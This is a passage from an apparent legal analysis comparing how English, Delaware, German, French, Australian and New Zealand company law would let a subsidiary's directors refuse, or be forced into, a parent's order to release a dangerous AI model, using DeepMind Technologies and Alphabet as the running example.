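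A later case involving Trenwick, a listed insurance group that grew by buying other insurers, tested how far this rule goes. The group's main American subsidiary, Trenwick America, became a primary guarantor of $260 million of the group's borrowing and took over about $190 million of other debt. Insurance claims then turned out much higher than the group had estimated, and the parent and Trenwick America both filed for bankruptcy in 2003. A trust that had taken over Trenwick America's legal claims sued the subsidiary's former directors, all group employees, for supporting the parent's strategy.

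In *Trenwick America Litigation Trust v. Ernst & Young, LLP, et al* (2006), Vice Chancellor Leo Strine of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims. He held that a subsidiary's board may support its parent's strategy unless this would make the subsidiary violate its legal obligations. The board does not have to repeat the parent's deliberations or second-guess its business judgment. The guarantees may have made Trenwick America less valuable, but so does an ordinary dividend, and a subsidiary isn't generally expected to withhold dividends for its own sake. In *Trenwick America Litigation Trust v. Ernst & Young* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision for Strine's reasons.

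Strine thought the directors of a subsidiary might, at most, have a duty not to help the parent in ways they know will leave the subsidiary unable to meet its obligations. He did not decide whether this duty exists, because Trenwick America still had net assets of more than $200 million after the group reorganised. He expected creditors to protect themselves mainly through their contracts and fraudulent transfer law. Under that law, a court can undo a deal if the company gave away value without a fair return and kept too little to run its business or pay its debts.

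In Delaware, the directors of a solvent subsidiary could give its parent a £1 billion model for free without seeking any benefit for the subsidiary. An English parent can usually get the same result, but it has to approve the gift.

#### When a Delaware subsidiary runs out of money

Some American courts used to hold that directors' duties extended to creditors once a company came close to insolvency. Vice Chancellor Laster (2015), in *Quadrant Structured Products Company, Ltd. v. Vertin*, explained that Delaware no longer recognises this "zone of insolvency". Creditors there gain the right to bring derivative claims, which are claims on the company's behalf, only when the company is insolvent.

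The case involved Athilon, which had guaranteed more than $50 billion of credit insurance with about $700 million of capital. After the 2008 financial crisis, its accounts showed a net worth of minus $513 million. The investment firm EBF bought much of Athilon's debt cheaply and then all of its shares. The EBF partner in charge had earlier written that he would pay "probably zero" for the shares, but owning them gave EBF control of the board.

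Quadrant, another creditor, complained that the board kept paying interest on EBF's notes when it could have deferred the payments, and that it paid excessive fees to an EBF affiliate. Quadrant also objected to the board's switch to riskier investments. EBF would collect much of the gain if those investments succeeded, while creditors who ranked ahead of it would bear the loss if they failed. The court allowed the complaints about payments to proceed but dismissed the one about risk.

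In 2015 Laster held that a creditor must show the company was insolvent when the creditor sued, but not that it stayed insolvent afterwards. The usual test of insolvency is whether the company's debts exceed the reasonable market value of its assets. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2015) concluded that the directors of an insolvent company have no special duty to adopt a more cautious business plan. A creditor of an AI subsidiary might therefore be able to challenge a free transfer of a model to the parent, but would struggle to challenge a dangerous release that the directors honestly expected to make money.

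These cases concern corporations, but Google LLC is a limited liability company and falls under a different Delaware statute. An LLC's operating agreement can reduce or remove its managers' fiduciary duties, although it cannot remove the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. In *CML V v Bax* (2011), the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors of an insolvent LLC cannot bring derivative claims.

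#### The release decision in Delaware

The directors of a Delaware corporation could safely approve the £500 million release if the parent wanted it. Under *Trenwick*, they probably would not have to repeat the parent's safety review.

Directors would find it harder to justify refusing the parent's order in Delaware than in England. They could vote no, because the order would not bind them unless the certificate of incorporation gave the parent that power. They could argue that a disaster would cost the parent far more than £500 million, and that its executives had misjudged its interests. But the parent's own board normally decides what is good for the parent, and the Delaware Court of Chancery described subsidiary directors as free to follow that board's direction. Directors who refused solely to protect the public would be in an even weaker position, because Delaware courts can treat acting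 for a purpose other than the corporation's best interests as bad faith.

The exception for legal obligations might help the directors. If the release broke a safety law, they could not approve it just because the parent had asked. If no such law applied, they might argue that releasing a model they knew to be dangerous would be negligent towards its victims. Neither *Anadarko* nor *Trenwick* settles whether that argument is enough, since both were disputes about money.

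The parent could dismiss the directors whatever their reasons. Section 141(k) of the Delaware Code generally lets the holders of a majority of the shares remove directors with or without cause. Stockholders can normally act by written consent, so a sole stockholder could replace the whole board the same day.

### Germany

How German law treats directors depends heavily on the type of company. An *Aktiengesellschaft* (AG), or stock corporation, has a management board and a supervisory board that appoints and monitors its members. Under section 76 of the Aktiengesetz (AktG), the statute for these companies, the management board runs the company on its own responsibility. Shareholders can decide a management question only if the management board asks them to.

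An AG's managers are also harder to dismiss than English directors. The supervisory board appoints them for up to five years and can remove them early only for a serious reason. A shareholder vote of no confidence counts as a serious reason, unless the shareholders' grounds are plainly irrelevant. A parent that owns all the shares can easily pass that vote, but only the supervisory board can carry out the dismissal. If the board refuses, the parent can replace the members it elected and try again.

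In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, employees can slow the dismissal of a manager because they normally elect half of the supervisory board. The board needs a two-thirds majority to dismiss a manager, and if the vote falls short, a mediation committee has a month to propose a solution. The shareholders' side can eventually win through the chair's extra vote. At an AI lab of that size, employees could therefore have about a month to publicise a safety dispute or persuade the parent to change its mind.

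#### Influence without a control agreement

A parent can still put pressure on the managers of a German stock corporation (AG). Section 311 of the Stock Corporation Act (AktG) forbids the parent to use its influence to make the AG do something disadvantageous unless it compensates the AG. The parent must pay, or give the AG a legal right to payment, by the end of the financial year. The managers write an annual report on the AG's dealings with the group. A parent that does not compensate the AG is liable for the damage.

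If a German AG gave its parent a €1 billion model, for example, it would need something of equivalent value in return. This protects the AG's creditors and any outside shareholders better than Delaware law does. The rule is less useful in the release example, because the subsidiary expects to make a profit. The managers could argue that the release was disadvantageous despite the expected profit, because no prudent, independent company would accept the risk of a disaster. But even if they were right, section 311 would require the parent to compensate only the company, not the people the model might harm.

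The AG's managers could still refuse to release the model, and the parent could not legally order them to release it. Of the standard arrangements compared here, an AG without a control agreement gives managers the most independence. The parent's main remedy would be to have them dismissed, which might take days in a small company and more than a month in a large one.

#### Influence with a control agreement

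The parent of a German AG can avoid most of these obstacles by signing a domination agreement, also called a control agreement, which places the AG's management under the parent's control (section 291). Shareholders holding at least three-quarters of the capital voting on the agreement must approve it, and it takes effect once it is on the public register. A sole shareholder can arrange this whenever it likes, though the paperwork and registration take some time.

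Under a control agreement, Germany's Stock Corporation Act allows the parent to give orders that harm the subsidiary if they serve the parent or the wider group (under the heading *Power of direction as well as liability and responsibilities*). The subsidiary's managers must obey even if they think an order is bad for the group, unless it manifestly does not serve the group's interests. If the supervisory board withholds its consent to a transaction, the parent can usually override the refusal by repeating the order.

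In return, section 302 requires the parent to cover the subsidiary's annual losses while the agreement lasts, and section 303 requires it to give creditors security when the agreement ends. The people who give orders for the parent must act with the care of a prudent manager and, in a dispute, must prove that they did. Creditors can enforce the subsidiary's claim against them if the subsidiary cannot pay. The subsidiary's managers are not liable for damage caused by obeying a binding order.

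Under a control agreement, the managers would almost certainly have to release the model. They might argue that a biological attack could ruin the whole group, so the order manifestly did not serve the group's interests. That argument would be hard to sustain if the parent's board had studied the same tests and expected a large profit. An order to break the law would not bind the managers, and many German lawyers think an order that would destroy the subsidiary would not bind them either. But neither limit clearly covers a lawful and profitable release.

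#### The GmbH

German subsidiaries are usually private limited companies (*Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung*, or GmbH) rather than AGs. A GmbH's shareholders can instruct its managing directors by ordinary resolution, even on day-to-day matters, and can generally dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. The managing directors would therefore have to release the model as soon as the sole shareholder passed the resolution.

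German law gives a sole shareholder wide control over a GmbH's business decisions, but illegal orders do not bind the directors, as in an AG. To protect creditors, the directors also cannot pay the shareholder money that the company needs to preserve its registered share capital. In its 2007 *Trihotel* decision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a shareholder who strips a GmbH of assets it needs to pay its debts, and so drives it into insolvency, can be liable to the company for the damage.

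### France

The French rule grew out of criminal law. A manager commits *abus de biens sociaux* (misuse of company assets) by using a company's assets in bad faith and against its interests, either for personal benefit or to favour another business in which the manager has an interest. The maximum penalty is normally five years in prison and a €375,000 fine. Unlike in England, the sole shareholder's approval does not excuse the manager, because the offence also protects the company and people who deal with it.

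Taken literally, the offence could make criminals of managers who routinely move money around a group. In the *Rozenblum* case of 1985, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, set out when one company may give financial help to another in its group:

- The companies must belong to a real group, and the help must serve a common economic, social or financial interest under a policy for the whole group.
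- The company giving the help must get something in return, and the help must not upset the balance between the companies' commitments to each other.
- The help must not exceed what the company can afford.

The defendants in *Rozenblum* did not meet these conditions, and the court upheld their convictions, but the conditions have become a useful defence for others. Suppose a French lab with €100 million in spare cash lends €20 million to a sister company that supplies its computing power, under a written plan for the group. The lab's managers would probably be safe, even if an unrelated lender would have charged more interest. They would be at much greater risk if they lent €300 million that the lab had to borrow, or gave money to a sister company that offered nothing in return.

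The conditions permit managers to help the group but do not oblige them to. They would matter in the release example if the parent took the £500 million and left the subsidiary to face any lawsuits, because the subsidiary would then bear a heavy burden for little or no return. If the subsidiary kept the profit, the release would be an ordinary business decision. Since 2019 the French Civil Code has required managers to run a company in its own interest while considering the social and environmental issues its activity raises. This gives a cautious manager a respectable reason to refuse, but it does not require managers to put safety first.

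The parent would still usually make the final decision. French groups often use a *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), a flexible type of company that can have a single shareholder. Its articles can reserve almost any decision for that shareholder and let it dismiss the president, the only officer an SAS must have, without a reason. A parent that had included these terms in the articles could approve the release itself or appoint a president who would.

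### Australia and New Zealand

Australian judges started from a strict version of the English rule. In *Walker v Wimborne* (1976), a liquidator sued directors who had moved money between companies they ran. The High Court of Australia held that the directors had to consider each company separately, including the interests of its creditors, and could not treat the group as one business.

Section 187 of Australia's Corporations Act 2001 makes an exception for wholly owned subsidiaries, under which a director who acts in the parent's best interests counts as acting in good faith in the subsidiary's best interests. The subsidiary's constitution must expressly authorise the director to do this, and the director must act in good faith for the parent. The subsidiary must also be solvent at the time and not become insolvent because of what the director does.

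A parent can add the necessary clause to the constitution by special resolution. Without that clause, the directors have to find some benefit to the subsidiary, much as they would in England. Section 187 deals only with good faith and best interests, so directors still owe a duty of care. A director who approved the release without asking whether anyone had tested the model could not rely on the section to excuse the carelessness.

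If the constitution has this clause, directors who think the release is good for the parent but bad for the public can approve it with little legal risk. Directors who believe a disaster would also ruin the parent could not honestly rely on section 187 to approve the release, and they would be free to refuse. The section does not require directors to do what the parent asks, but the sole shareholder of an ordinary Australian private company can usually remove a director by signing a written record of its decision.

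In New Zealand, section 131(2) of the Companies Act 1993 allows a director of a wholly owned subsidiary to do what the director believes is best for the parent, even if it may be bad for the subsidiary, as long as the subsidiary's constitution expressly permits this. Unlike the similar Australian section, it does not require the subsidiary to be solvent. A 2023 amendment confirmed that directors can consider matters other than maximising profit, such as environmental and social ones, which most lawyers thought they could do already.

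The result would probably be the same as in Australia. The directors could approve the release for the parent's benefit, or refuse it if they honestly believed it would harm the parent. The sole shareholder could then replace them.

New Zealand protects creditors through other parts of the Act. Directors must not carry on business in a way likely to create a substantial risk of serious loss to creditors, or commit the company to obligations they do not reasonably believe it can perform. New Zealand also goes further than most countries in disregarding the separation between companies in a group. If a subsidiary fails, a court can order a related company to pay some or all of the subsidiary's debts where that would be just.

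Mainzeal, a New Zealand construction company that collapsed in 2013, had lent large sums to related companies and traded for years with more debts than assets, relying on assurances that its group would support it. The support proved inadequate. In 2023 New Zealand's Supreme Court upheld the directors' liability and set compensation at NZ$39.8 million plus interest. The decision suggests that directors who rely on a parent's promise of support, as DeepMind Technologies' directors do, should find out before they need the money whether they could enforce the promise.

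### Attempts at a European rule

A multinational group may ask the directors of its subsidiaries in several European countries to do something that is routine in one country and risky in another. Supporters of an EU rule on "group interest" want directors across the EU to know when they can put the group's interests ahead of the subsidiary's. Critics worry that the rule would make it easier to strip a subsidiary of money its creditors were counting on. Countries disagree about how to balance these concerns, and those that already have their own systems are reluctant to give them up.

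The European Commission circulated a draft directive on company groups in the 1970s and revised it in 1984. The draft was close to the German model, and it attracted so little support that the Commission never formally proposed it. Academics later favoured something closer to *Rozenblum*, which is simpler and does not require a formal agreement. In 2012 the Commission promised an initiative by 2014 to improve recognition of the group interest, but no general law followed.

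The European Commission proposed a new kind of single-member company in 2014. The original draft would have let the sole shareholder give the directors instructions, but instructions that broke the law or the company's articles would not have bound them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2018 after opposition, partly from people who feared that companies would use it to avoid national rules on tax and employee representation. A narrower law, also from 2014, allows companies in a banking group to agree in advance to support one another financially, subject to conditions and a regulator's approval.

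As of 2026, the EU still has no general rule on group interest. The Commission has turned to an optional type of company, often called the "28th regime" or "EU Inc.", meant to let start-ups operate under one set of rules across the Union. Even if that succeeds, existing AGs, GmbHs and SASs would stay under national law unless they converted. The change would not affect DeepMind Technologies, because the UK has left the EU.

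A rule on group interest would probably do little for AI safety. It would protect directors who agree to their parent company's requests, but the directors in the release example want protection for refusing one.

### The regimes compared

The table assumes a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary, except in the last column, which also covers what happens if it fails.

| Regime | Whose interest governs | Do the parent's instructions bind the directors? | What protects creditors |
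|---|---|---|---|
| England | The subsidiary's, for its member's benefit | Yes, if the articles allow it and the parent follows the procedure | Duty to consider creditors at or near insolvency; limits on payments to shareholders |
| Delaware corporation | The parent's | Not formally, unless the certificate of incorporation provides for it | Contracts; fraudulent transfer law; derivative claims once the company is insolvent |
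| German AG, no control agreement | The subsidiary's | No | The parent must compensate the company for disadvantages it causes |
| German AG, control agreement | The group's, when the parent gives an order | Yes, unless the order is illegal or manifestly does not serve the group | The parent covers annual losses and gives security when the agreement ends |
| German GmbH | Largely the shareholder's | Yes, by shareholder resolution, unless illegal | Protection of share capital; liability for stripping the company of assets |
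| France | The subsidiary's, with room for the group under *Rozenblum* | Not generally, but an SAS's articles can reserve decisions for the shareholder | Criminal penalties for misusing assets; managers' liability for mismanagement if the company fails |
| Australia | The subsidiary's, or the parent's if the constitution allows | Not generally | Section 187 requires solvency; directors and sometimes the parent are liable for insolvent trading |
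| New Zealand | The subsidiary's, or the parent's if the constitution allows | Not generally | Liability for reckless trading; courts can make related companies contribute |

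## What directors may not do for the parent, and who can enforce it

In England, a sole shareholder can instruct its subsidiary's directors, replace them and forgive most of their mistakes. But its approval does not protect directors who sacrifice the interests of an insolvent company's creditors, pay out money the company may not distribute, or break the law. These limits mainly protect people outside the group. Would they also stop the release of a dangerous AI model?

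### The duty to consider creditors

Section 172(3) of the Companies Act makes the duty to promote a company's success subject to any rule that requires directors to consider creditors or act in their interests. Parliament left the details to the courts because its advisers disagreed about them. The Court of Appeal had already applied such a rule in 1987, in *West Mercia Safetywear Ltd v Dodd*. Mr Dodd, a director of an insolvent subsidiary, moved £4,000 from its account to its parent's overdrawn account. He had personally guaranteed the parent's overdraft, so the transfer reduced what he might have to pay. The court held that he had breached his duty to the subsidiary and ordered him to repay the money.

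The leading case is now the UK Supreme Court's *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA and others* (2022). It concerned AWA, a company that no longer traded and existed only because it would have to pay for cleaning up pollution, a bill nobody could estimate precisely. In May 2009 AWA's directors paid a dividend of €135 million to Sequana, its parent and only shareholder, by cancelling most of a debt that Sequana owed it. AWA was solvent then, but it went into insolvent administration almost ten years later.

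BTI, which had acquired AWA's legal claims, sued the directors for the amount of the dividend. It argued that directors must consider creditors as soon as there is a real risk of insolvency. All five judges rejected this argument. Lord Briggs thought the duty begins when a company is insolvent or about to become so, or when an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. For this purpose a company is insolvent if its debts exceed its assets, or if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due.

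Lord Briggs did not want to discourage ordinary business risks. Some companies face a real risk of insolvency for most of their lives and never fail. In March 2020, many travel and hospitality companies must have seemed at risk because of the pandemic, but some recovered without becoming insolvent.

Under the creditor duty, directors must give creditors' interests more weight as the company's financial position worsens. While there is a realistic chance of recovery, directors balance those interests against the shareholders', partly by asking who would lose most if their plan failed. Once an insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, only the creditors' interests count. The directors still owe this duty to the company, so a creditor cannot sue them for breach just because the creditor has lost money.

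AWA's directors won even though the trial judge found that they had thought about creditors only in order to harm them. A different rule, section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986, lets a court reverse a transaction at an undervalue that was meant to put assets beyond creditors' reach. AWA's main creditor won a claim against Sequana under that section, but Sequana then went into insolvent liquidation and repaid nothing.

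Sequana makes it less likely that the creditor duty will make AI companies careful. Suppose that releasing a model would give DeepMind Technologies a 5% chance of facing £10 billion in claims. The claims would be about 18 times the company's net assets, so they would ruin it unless Google paid them. But a 5% chance of ruin does not make insolvency probable or imminent, so the creditor duty would not apply. The claims would also be more speculative than those in Sequana, where AWA's pollution had already happened.

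Because DeepMind Technologies owes most of its debts to other Alphabet companies, directors who put its creditors first would mostly be protecting Alphabet, unless outsiders acquired large new claims.

### Wrongful trading

Directors face a stricter rule once they know, or ought to realise, that the company has no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation or administration. Section 214 of the Insolvency Act then requires them to take every step they should to minimise creditors' losses. If a director fails to do so and the company goes into insolvent liquidation, the liquidator can ask a court to make the director contribute to the company's assets. Administrators have a similar power.

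Honest optimism is not a defence, because the court applies the same standard of diligence as under the duty of care.

If a court ordered DeepMind Technologies to pay £2 billion in damages, Yi and Bohan would need to find out at once whether Google LLC's promise of support was binding and covered the damages. If Google refused to pay and they kept running up bills, hoping it would change its decision, they could become personally liable. An Alphabet company that had been giving them instructions could also be liable as a shadow director, because the exemption for parent companies does not cover wrongful trading.

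### DeepMind's £175 million dividend

A solvent company is also limited in what it can give its shareholders. Section 830, in the Companies Act's *Part 23 Distributions* (2013), allows a company to make distributions, most commonly dividends, only out of its accumulated realised profits, less its accumulated realised losses. Shareholders cannot waive this rule, even unanimously.

In 2023 DeepMind Technologies paid DeepMind Holdings a dividend of £175 million. The company's profit and loss account, which records its accumulated profits and losses, was negative before and after the payment:

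| £ million | Profit and loss account | Capital contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | −670.6 | 1,114.8 | 444.3 |
| Profit for the year | +112.9 | – | +112.9 |
| Dividend | −175.0 | – | −175.0 |
| End of 2023 | −732.6 | 1,114.8 | 382.2 |

*Figures may not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Whether DeepMind Technologies had profits to distribute depends on the capital contribution, which its accounts describe as money or other value from its owners that it never has to repay. At first glance, the company seems to have had no distributable profits.

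The Companies Act leaves the meaning of "realised" to generally accepted accounting principles. The main source for these is *Guidance on realised and distributable profits under the Companies Act 2006* (2017), by the professional accountancy bodies ICAEW and ICAS. ICAEW confirmed in its *Introduction to the law on dividends* (2020) that the guidance was still in effect.

Under the guidance, a gift from a company's owner counts as a profit. Whether that profit is realised depends on the form of the gift:

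- Cash counts as realised, and so does an asset that the company can readily convert to cash.
- Cancelling a debt that the company owes also counts.
- A promise to pay counts if the owner can pay within a reasonable time and both sides expect it to.
- A building usually does not count until the company sells it.
- A loan does not count, even if accounting rules treat part of it as a contribution.

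Accountants also have to consider linked transactions together. If a parent gave its subsidiary £100 million on condition that the subsidiary used the money to buy a building from the parent, the subsidiary would in effect have received a building.

Given its balances at the start of 2023, DeepMind Technologies needed about £846 million of the contribution to count as realised to cover the £670.6 million deficit and the £175 million dividend. If the whole contribution counted, the company could have distributed up to £444 million.

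The 2023 accounts do not show what form the contribution took. According to press reports on the company's 2019 accounts, a Google company in Ireland had waived about £1.1 billion in loans and interest. If the contribution came from that waiver, it would normally count as realised profit because it cancelled a debt, and the dividend would have been well within the limit.

Nothing in these figures suggests that the dividend was improper. Companies do not have to show their distributable profits separately, and Ernst & Young gave the accounts a clean audit opinion. The directors also had to consider whether the company could still pay its debts after the dividend. It probably could do so easily, given its net assets and Google's support.

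A shareholder that knew or should have known that a dividend was unlawful must repay it. Directors who authorised the dividend may have to make up the money themselves.

#### Giving away a model

A company can make a distribution without calling it one. If a subsidiary sells something to its parent or a sister company too cheaply, a court looks at the purpose and substance of the deal and may treat it as a distribution. The same can happen if the subsidiary guarantees another group company's debt without charging a market fee.

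These rules could apply if DeepMind Technologies gave Google LLC a model worth £1 billion. Under section 845, the size of the distribution would depend on the model's book value, not its market value. Because the company records its research spending as an expense, a model it had developed would probably have a book value of zero, so the distribution would also be zero.

Section 845 applies only if the company has some distributable profits, though ICAEW and ICAS say a penny is enough. If the capital contribution did not count as a realised profit, DeepMind Technologies would have a large deficit and could not rely on section 845. Giving away the model might then be an unlawful return of capital, even if DeepMind Holdings approved it.

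Whether the directors may give away a valuable AI model could therefore depend on an accounting question about an old contribution. But Google could avoid the problem by paying a fair price, and the rules would not stop it from buying a dangerous model.

### Laws that bind the subsidiary itself

A parent cannot authorise its subsidiary to break the law. A regulator or an injured person can also take action against the subsidiary by name, because it is a separate legal person. DeepMind Technologies faced such action after it received the medical records of about 1.6 million patients.

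The records came from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals. In 2015 the Royal Free asked DeepMind to develop a system for detecting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. DeepMind's app, Streams, was meant to alert doctors to patients at risk. The Royal Free sent DeepMind a large batch of past records that October and set up a live feed of new ones at about the same time. Doctors did not start using the app until February 2017.

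In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, found that the Royal Free hospital trust had broken that law. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) announcement, the trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their data to test the Streams app. The ICO asked the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices. The law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* explains that the ICO did not impose a fine and that Streams could continue to use the data.

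The ICO found against the hospital trust, not DeepMind. An independent review concluded that DeepMind had not broken data protection law because it was only a "processor", handling data on the trust's behalf, rather than a "controller", which decides how and why to use it (IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law*).

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, then tried to get compensation from the companies. He started a data protection claim in 2021 on behalf of all the patients, but dropped it after the Supreme Court rejected a similar mass claim against Google. In April 2022 he sued Google UK Limited and DeepMind Technologies Limited for misusing private information. Among other things, he complained that the companies had a contractual right to use the records for more than patient care, and that they had used them to develop the app and improve their commercial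 prospects.

In *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), the High Court struck out the claim without a trial. Prismall was suing on behalf of about 1.6 million people, so he had given up any compensation that depended on a patient's individual circumstances. He therefore had to show that even the patient with the weakest case had a realistic claim for more than trivial damages, and the judge found that he could not. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024 (*Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024)). *Court of Appeal hands down judgment on the use of representative actions* (2024), published by 11KBW, the chambers of Prismall's barristers, reports that the judges thought a claim of this kind would always be "very difficult to bring".

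Neither court decided whether DeepMind Technologies had misused anyone's records. The company won because of how Prismall framed the claim, and a patient with a stronger individual case might have done better.

The affair also shows how confusing a corporate group can be for outsiders. The data-sharing agreement that Google UK signed with the Royal Free described DeepMind as "a group within Google UK Ltd", although DeepMind Technologies was a separate company. Prismall dealt with this by suing both companies, and the High Court did not need to distinguish between their roles at that stage.

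The directors were not defendants in Prismall's case. A director may be liable for a company's wrong if they personally took part in it or knowingly brought it about, but liability is not automatic. Some statutes, including UK health and safety law and data protection law, can also make a director criminally liable if the company commits an offence with the director's consent or because of the director's neglect. The parent's approval would not be a defence.

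### When the parent has a duty of its own

Someone injured by a subsidiary may prefer to sue its parent, which usually has more money. The parent may be liable if it was careless itself, but not merely because it owns the subsidiary.

In *Vedanta Resources PLC v Lungowe* (2019), more than 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the Zambian company that ran a copper mine and its British parent, Vedanta, saying that the mine had polluted their water. The Supreme Court let their claim go ahead in England. Lord Briggs said that a parent's duty of care depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the subsidiary's relevant activities. The villagers' case was helped by material Vedanta had published, which suggested that it oversaw environmental standards at its mines.

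The Supreme Court took the same approach in *Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell Plc* (2021), which concerned oil spills in Nigeria. It rejected the Court of Appeal's view that, as a general rule, a parent does not take on a duty of care merely by setting policies for the whole group. It also said that a parent can control a subsidiary without managing the activity that causes the harm. Both cases were about whether the claims could proceed, so neither decided whether the parent was liable.

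Google would find it hard to argue that it owns its AI business without managing it, because Kavukcuoglu, who runs Gemini development, reports to Pichai. If carelessness in that work injured someone, the victim could argue that Google LLC, or perhaps Alphabet, had a duty of care because its own managers were in charge. The victim would still have to prove that the company was careless and caused the injury. That would be harder if a criminal used the model to cause the injury, because English courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for what another did deliberately.

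This kind of liability gives Alphabet a financial reason to care about safety, but it does not give the directors of DeepMind Technologies more power. It might even encourage Alphabet to supervise them more closely, since Alphabet could have to pay for their mistakes.

### Who can enforce the directors' duties

#### The company and its shareholder

A claim against directors for breach of duty normally belongs to the company. Its board decides whether to sue, and Yi and Bohan are unlikely to sue themselves. DeepMind Holdings could appoint new directors to bring the claim, but it would have little reason to if the old directors had done what the group wanted.

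DeepMind Holdings can also end the company's claim by ratifying (forgiving) the breach under section 239 of the Companies Act. The section covers negligence as well as breaches of other duties.

Shareholders cannot ratify a directors' decision if the company is already insolvent or if the decision would make it insolvent. In the Sequana case, Lord Reed went further, saying that shareholders cannot ratify a transaction that would "jeopardise the company's solvency" or cause loss to creditors. Lord Briggs did not think a real risk of insolvency was enough to prevent ratification.

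Part 11 of the Companies Act lets a member bring a derivative claim against a director. The member needs the court's permission, and the court must refuse it if the company has authorised or ratified what the director did. This procedure mainly helps minority shareholders, who cannot make the board sue. DeepMind Holdings is the only member of DeepMind Technologies, so nobody else can bring a claim under Part 11, and it does not need one itself because it controls the board.

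Alphabet's shareholders are not members of DeepMind Technologies. English judges have sometimes let a shareholder of a parent company sue on behalf of its subsidiary, but only when the alleged wrongdoers control both companies and are blocking a claim. Shareholders who simply disagreed with Alphabet about AI safety would not meet that condition.

#### Liquidators and the government

If DeepMind Technologies became insolvent, a liquidator would take control of its legal claims. Without needing Alphabet's support, the liquidator could sue the directors for past breaches and for wrongful trading, or sell the company's claims. A creditor could also ask the court to make a director repay money to the company. But, as in the *Multinational Gas* case, the liquidator could not sue the directors over a decision that the shareholder had validly approved while the company was solvent.

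The government can act without the shareholder's agreement. Under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, it can ask a court to ban an unfit person from being a director. If the company has become insolvent, the ban lasts between two and 15 years. The government can also seek a ban of up to 15 years after investigating a solvent company, if it thinks a ban is in the public interest.

When courts decide whether someone is unfit to be a director, they have to consider the harm the person's conduct could have caused as well as the harm it did cause. That might cover a director who approved a dangerous model without asking about the test results, even if nobody had been hurt. But disqualification cases are mostly about unpaid taxes, missing records and fraud, and a ban would come too late to stop the release.

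#### Insurance for the directors

Yi and Bohan also have some financial protection. DeepMind Technologies reported in its 2023 accounts that each director had an indemnity, a promise to cover certain costs of claims against them. The Alphabet group had liability insurance for them. The company cannot legally indemnify a director for criminal fines or for damages the director owes the company, but insurance can cover some of what an indemnity cannot.

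This protection is common, and few people would become directors without it. It could help a director who was sued after refusing to release a model. It would also reduce the personal risk to a director who approved the release.

#### Employees and the public

Employees and the public cannot sue for a breach of section 172, because directors owe that duty only to the company. If every affected person could sue, judges would constantly have to decide how a board should have weighed one group's interests against another's.

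Other laws let a worker sue over an unfair dismissal, and may let a person injured by a product sue the company that made it.

### ClientEarth v Shell

DeepMind Technologies has no outside shareholders who could sue its directors, but a claim over safety would be difficult even if it had some. ClientEarth's 2023 claim against Shell's directors, which it brought as a shareholder, failed.

The environmental group, which owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court for permission to bring a derivative claim against Shell's 11 directors. It argued that the directors had breached both section 172 and the duty of care because their plan for dealing with climate change was inadequate. Some large investors supported the claim.

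Mr Justice Trower refused permission in May 2023, and again in July after a hearing. ClientEarth had to show that the directors' approach was outside the range of reasonable decisions, but its evidence did not show this. Shell's directors had to weigh climate risk against many other things, and there was no generally accepted way for a company like Shell to meet its climate targets. The judge also refused to add specific climate duties to the Act's general duties.

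The judge also held ClientEarth's motives against it. Because its shareholding was so small, the judge inferred that it was mainly trying to advance its own climate policies rather than to benefit Shell's shareholders as a whole. Most shareholders who voted had also supported Shell's strategy. Later that year, the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal.

A shareholder suing over AI safety would have similar problems. Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced models are and which tests a developer should run, so directors could usually find a respectable expert who supported their decision. A campaign group that bought a few shares to sue would also have trouble persuading a judge that it was acting for the company.

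The shareholder would have a stronger case if the directors had never considered the danger, or had hidden bad test results from the rest of the board. The court could then judge how the directors behaved without deciding how much risk was too much.

### A lawful but dangerous release

Suppose Yi and Bohan approve the release of a model that their own researchers think has a 5% chance of helping someone start a pandemic. DeepMind Technologies is solvent, no law forbids the release, and DeepMind Holdings has read the test results and approved the release in writing.

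Before the release, nobody outside the group could use the directors' duties to stop it. The company would not sue because its board and its shareholder both support the decision. Creditors could not object because insolvency is unlikely. The distribution rules would not apply, since the company is not giving anything to its shareholder.

If the pandemic happened, victims could sue DeepMind Technologies, and perhaps Google LLC, for negligence. Those claims might bankrupt DeepMind Technologies, and a liquidator would then examine the decision to release the model. The directors would reply that their only shareholder had approved the release while the company was solvent. Under Lord Briggs's approach they would probably win, although the liquidator could use Lord Reed's wording to argue that the release had jeopardised the company's solvency. The government might also try to disqualify the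 directors.

If the researchers instead thought a ruinous disaster was more likely than not, Yi and Bohan would have to consider creditors before approving the release, and DeepMind Holdings probably could not forgive them for failing to do so. But a model could be far too dangerous to release even if the risk were well below 50%.

A specific law against the release would change the directors' position much more. They could not approve the release however low the risk, whatever the parent wanted, and the authorities could enforce the law against DeepMind Technologies before any disaster occurred. The law's usefulness would depend on which releases it prohibited and whether it also covered the other Alphabet companies that could release the model instead.

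## Ways to give a subsidiary board powers its parent cannot easily remove

Alphabet's leaders might want DeepMind Technologies' board to be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, perhaps to reassure a government or to protect the company from their own successors. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for something similar. An informal promise wouldn't be enough, because DeepMind Holdings, the sole shareholder, can rewrite the articles and replace the directors in a day.

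The tools below differ mainly in whether an outsider has a legal right to object. In the examples, the outsider is an independent charity called the Trust.

### A safety purpose in the articles

DeepMind Holdings could add a safety purpose to the articles, which would let Yi and Bohan put safety ahead of the shareholder's profit. The new article could also forbid them to approve a model that fails certain tests. The articles of United Utilities, a water group, have a part headed "Purpose".

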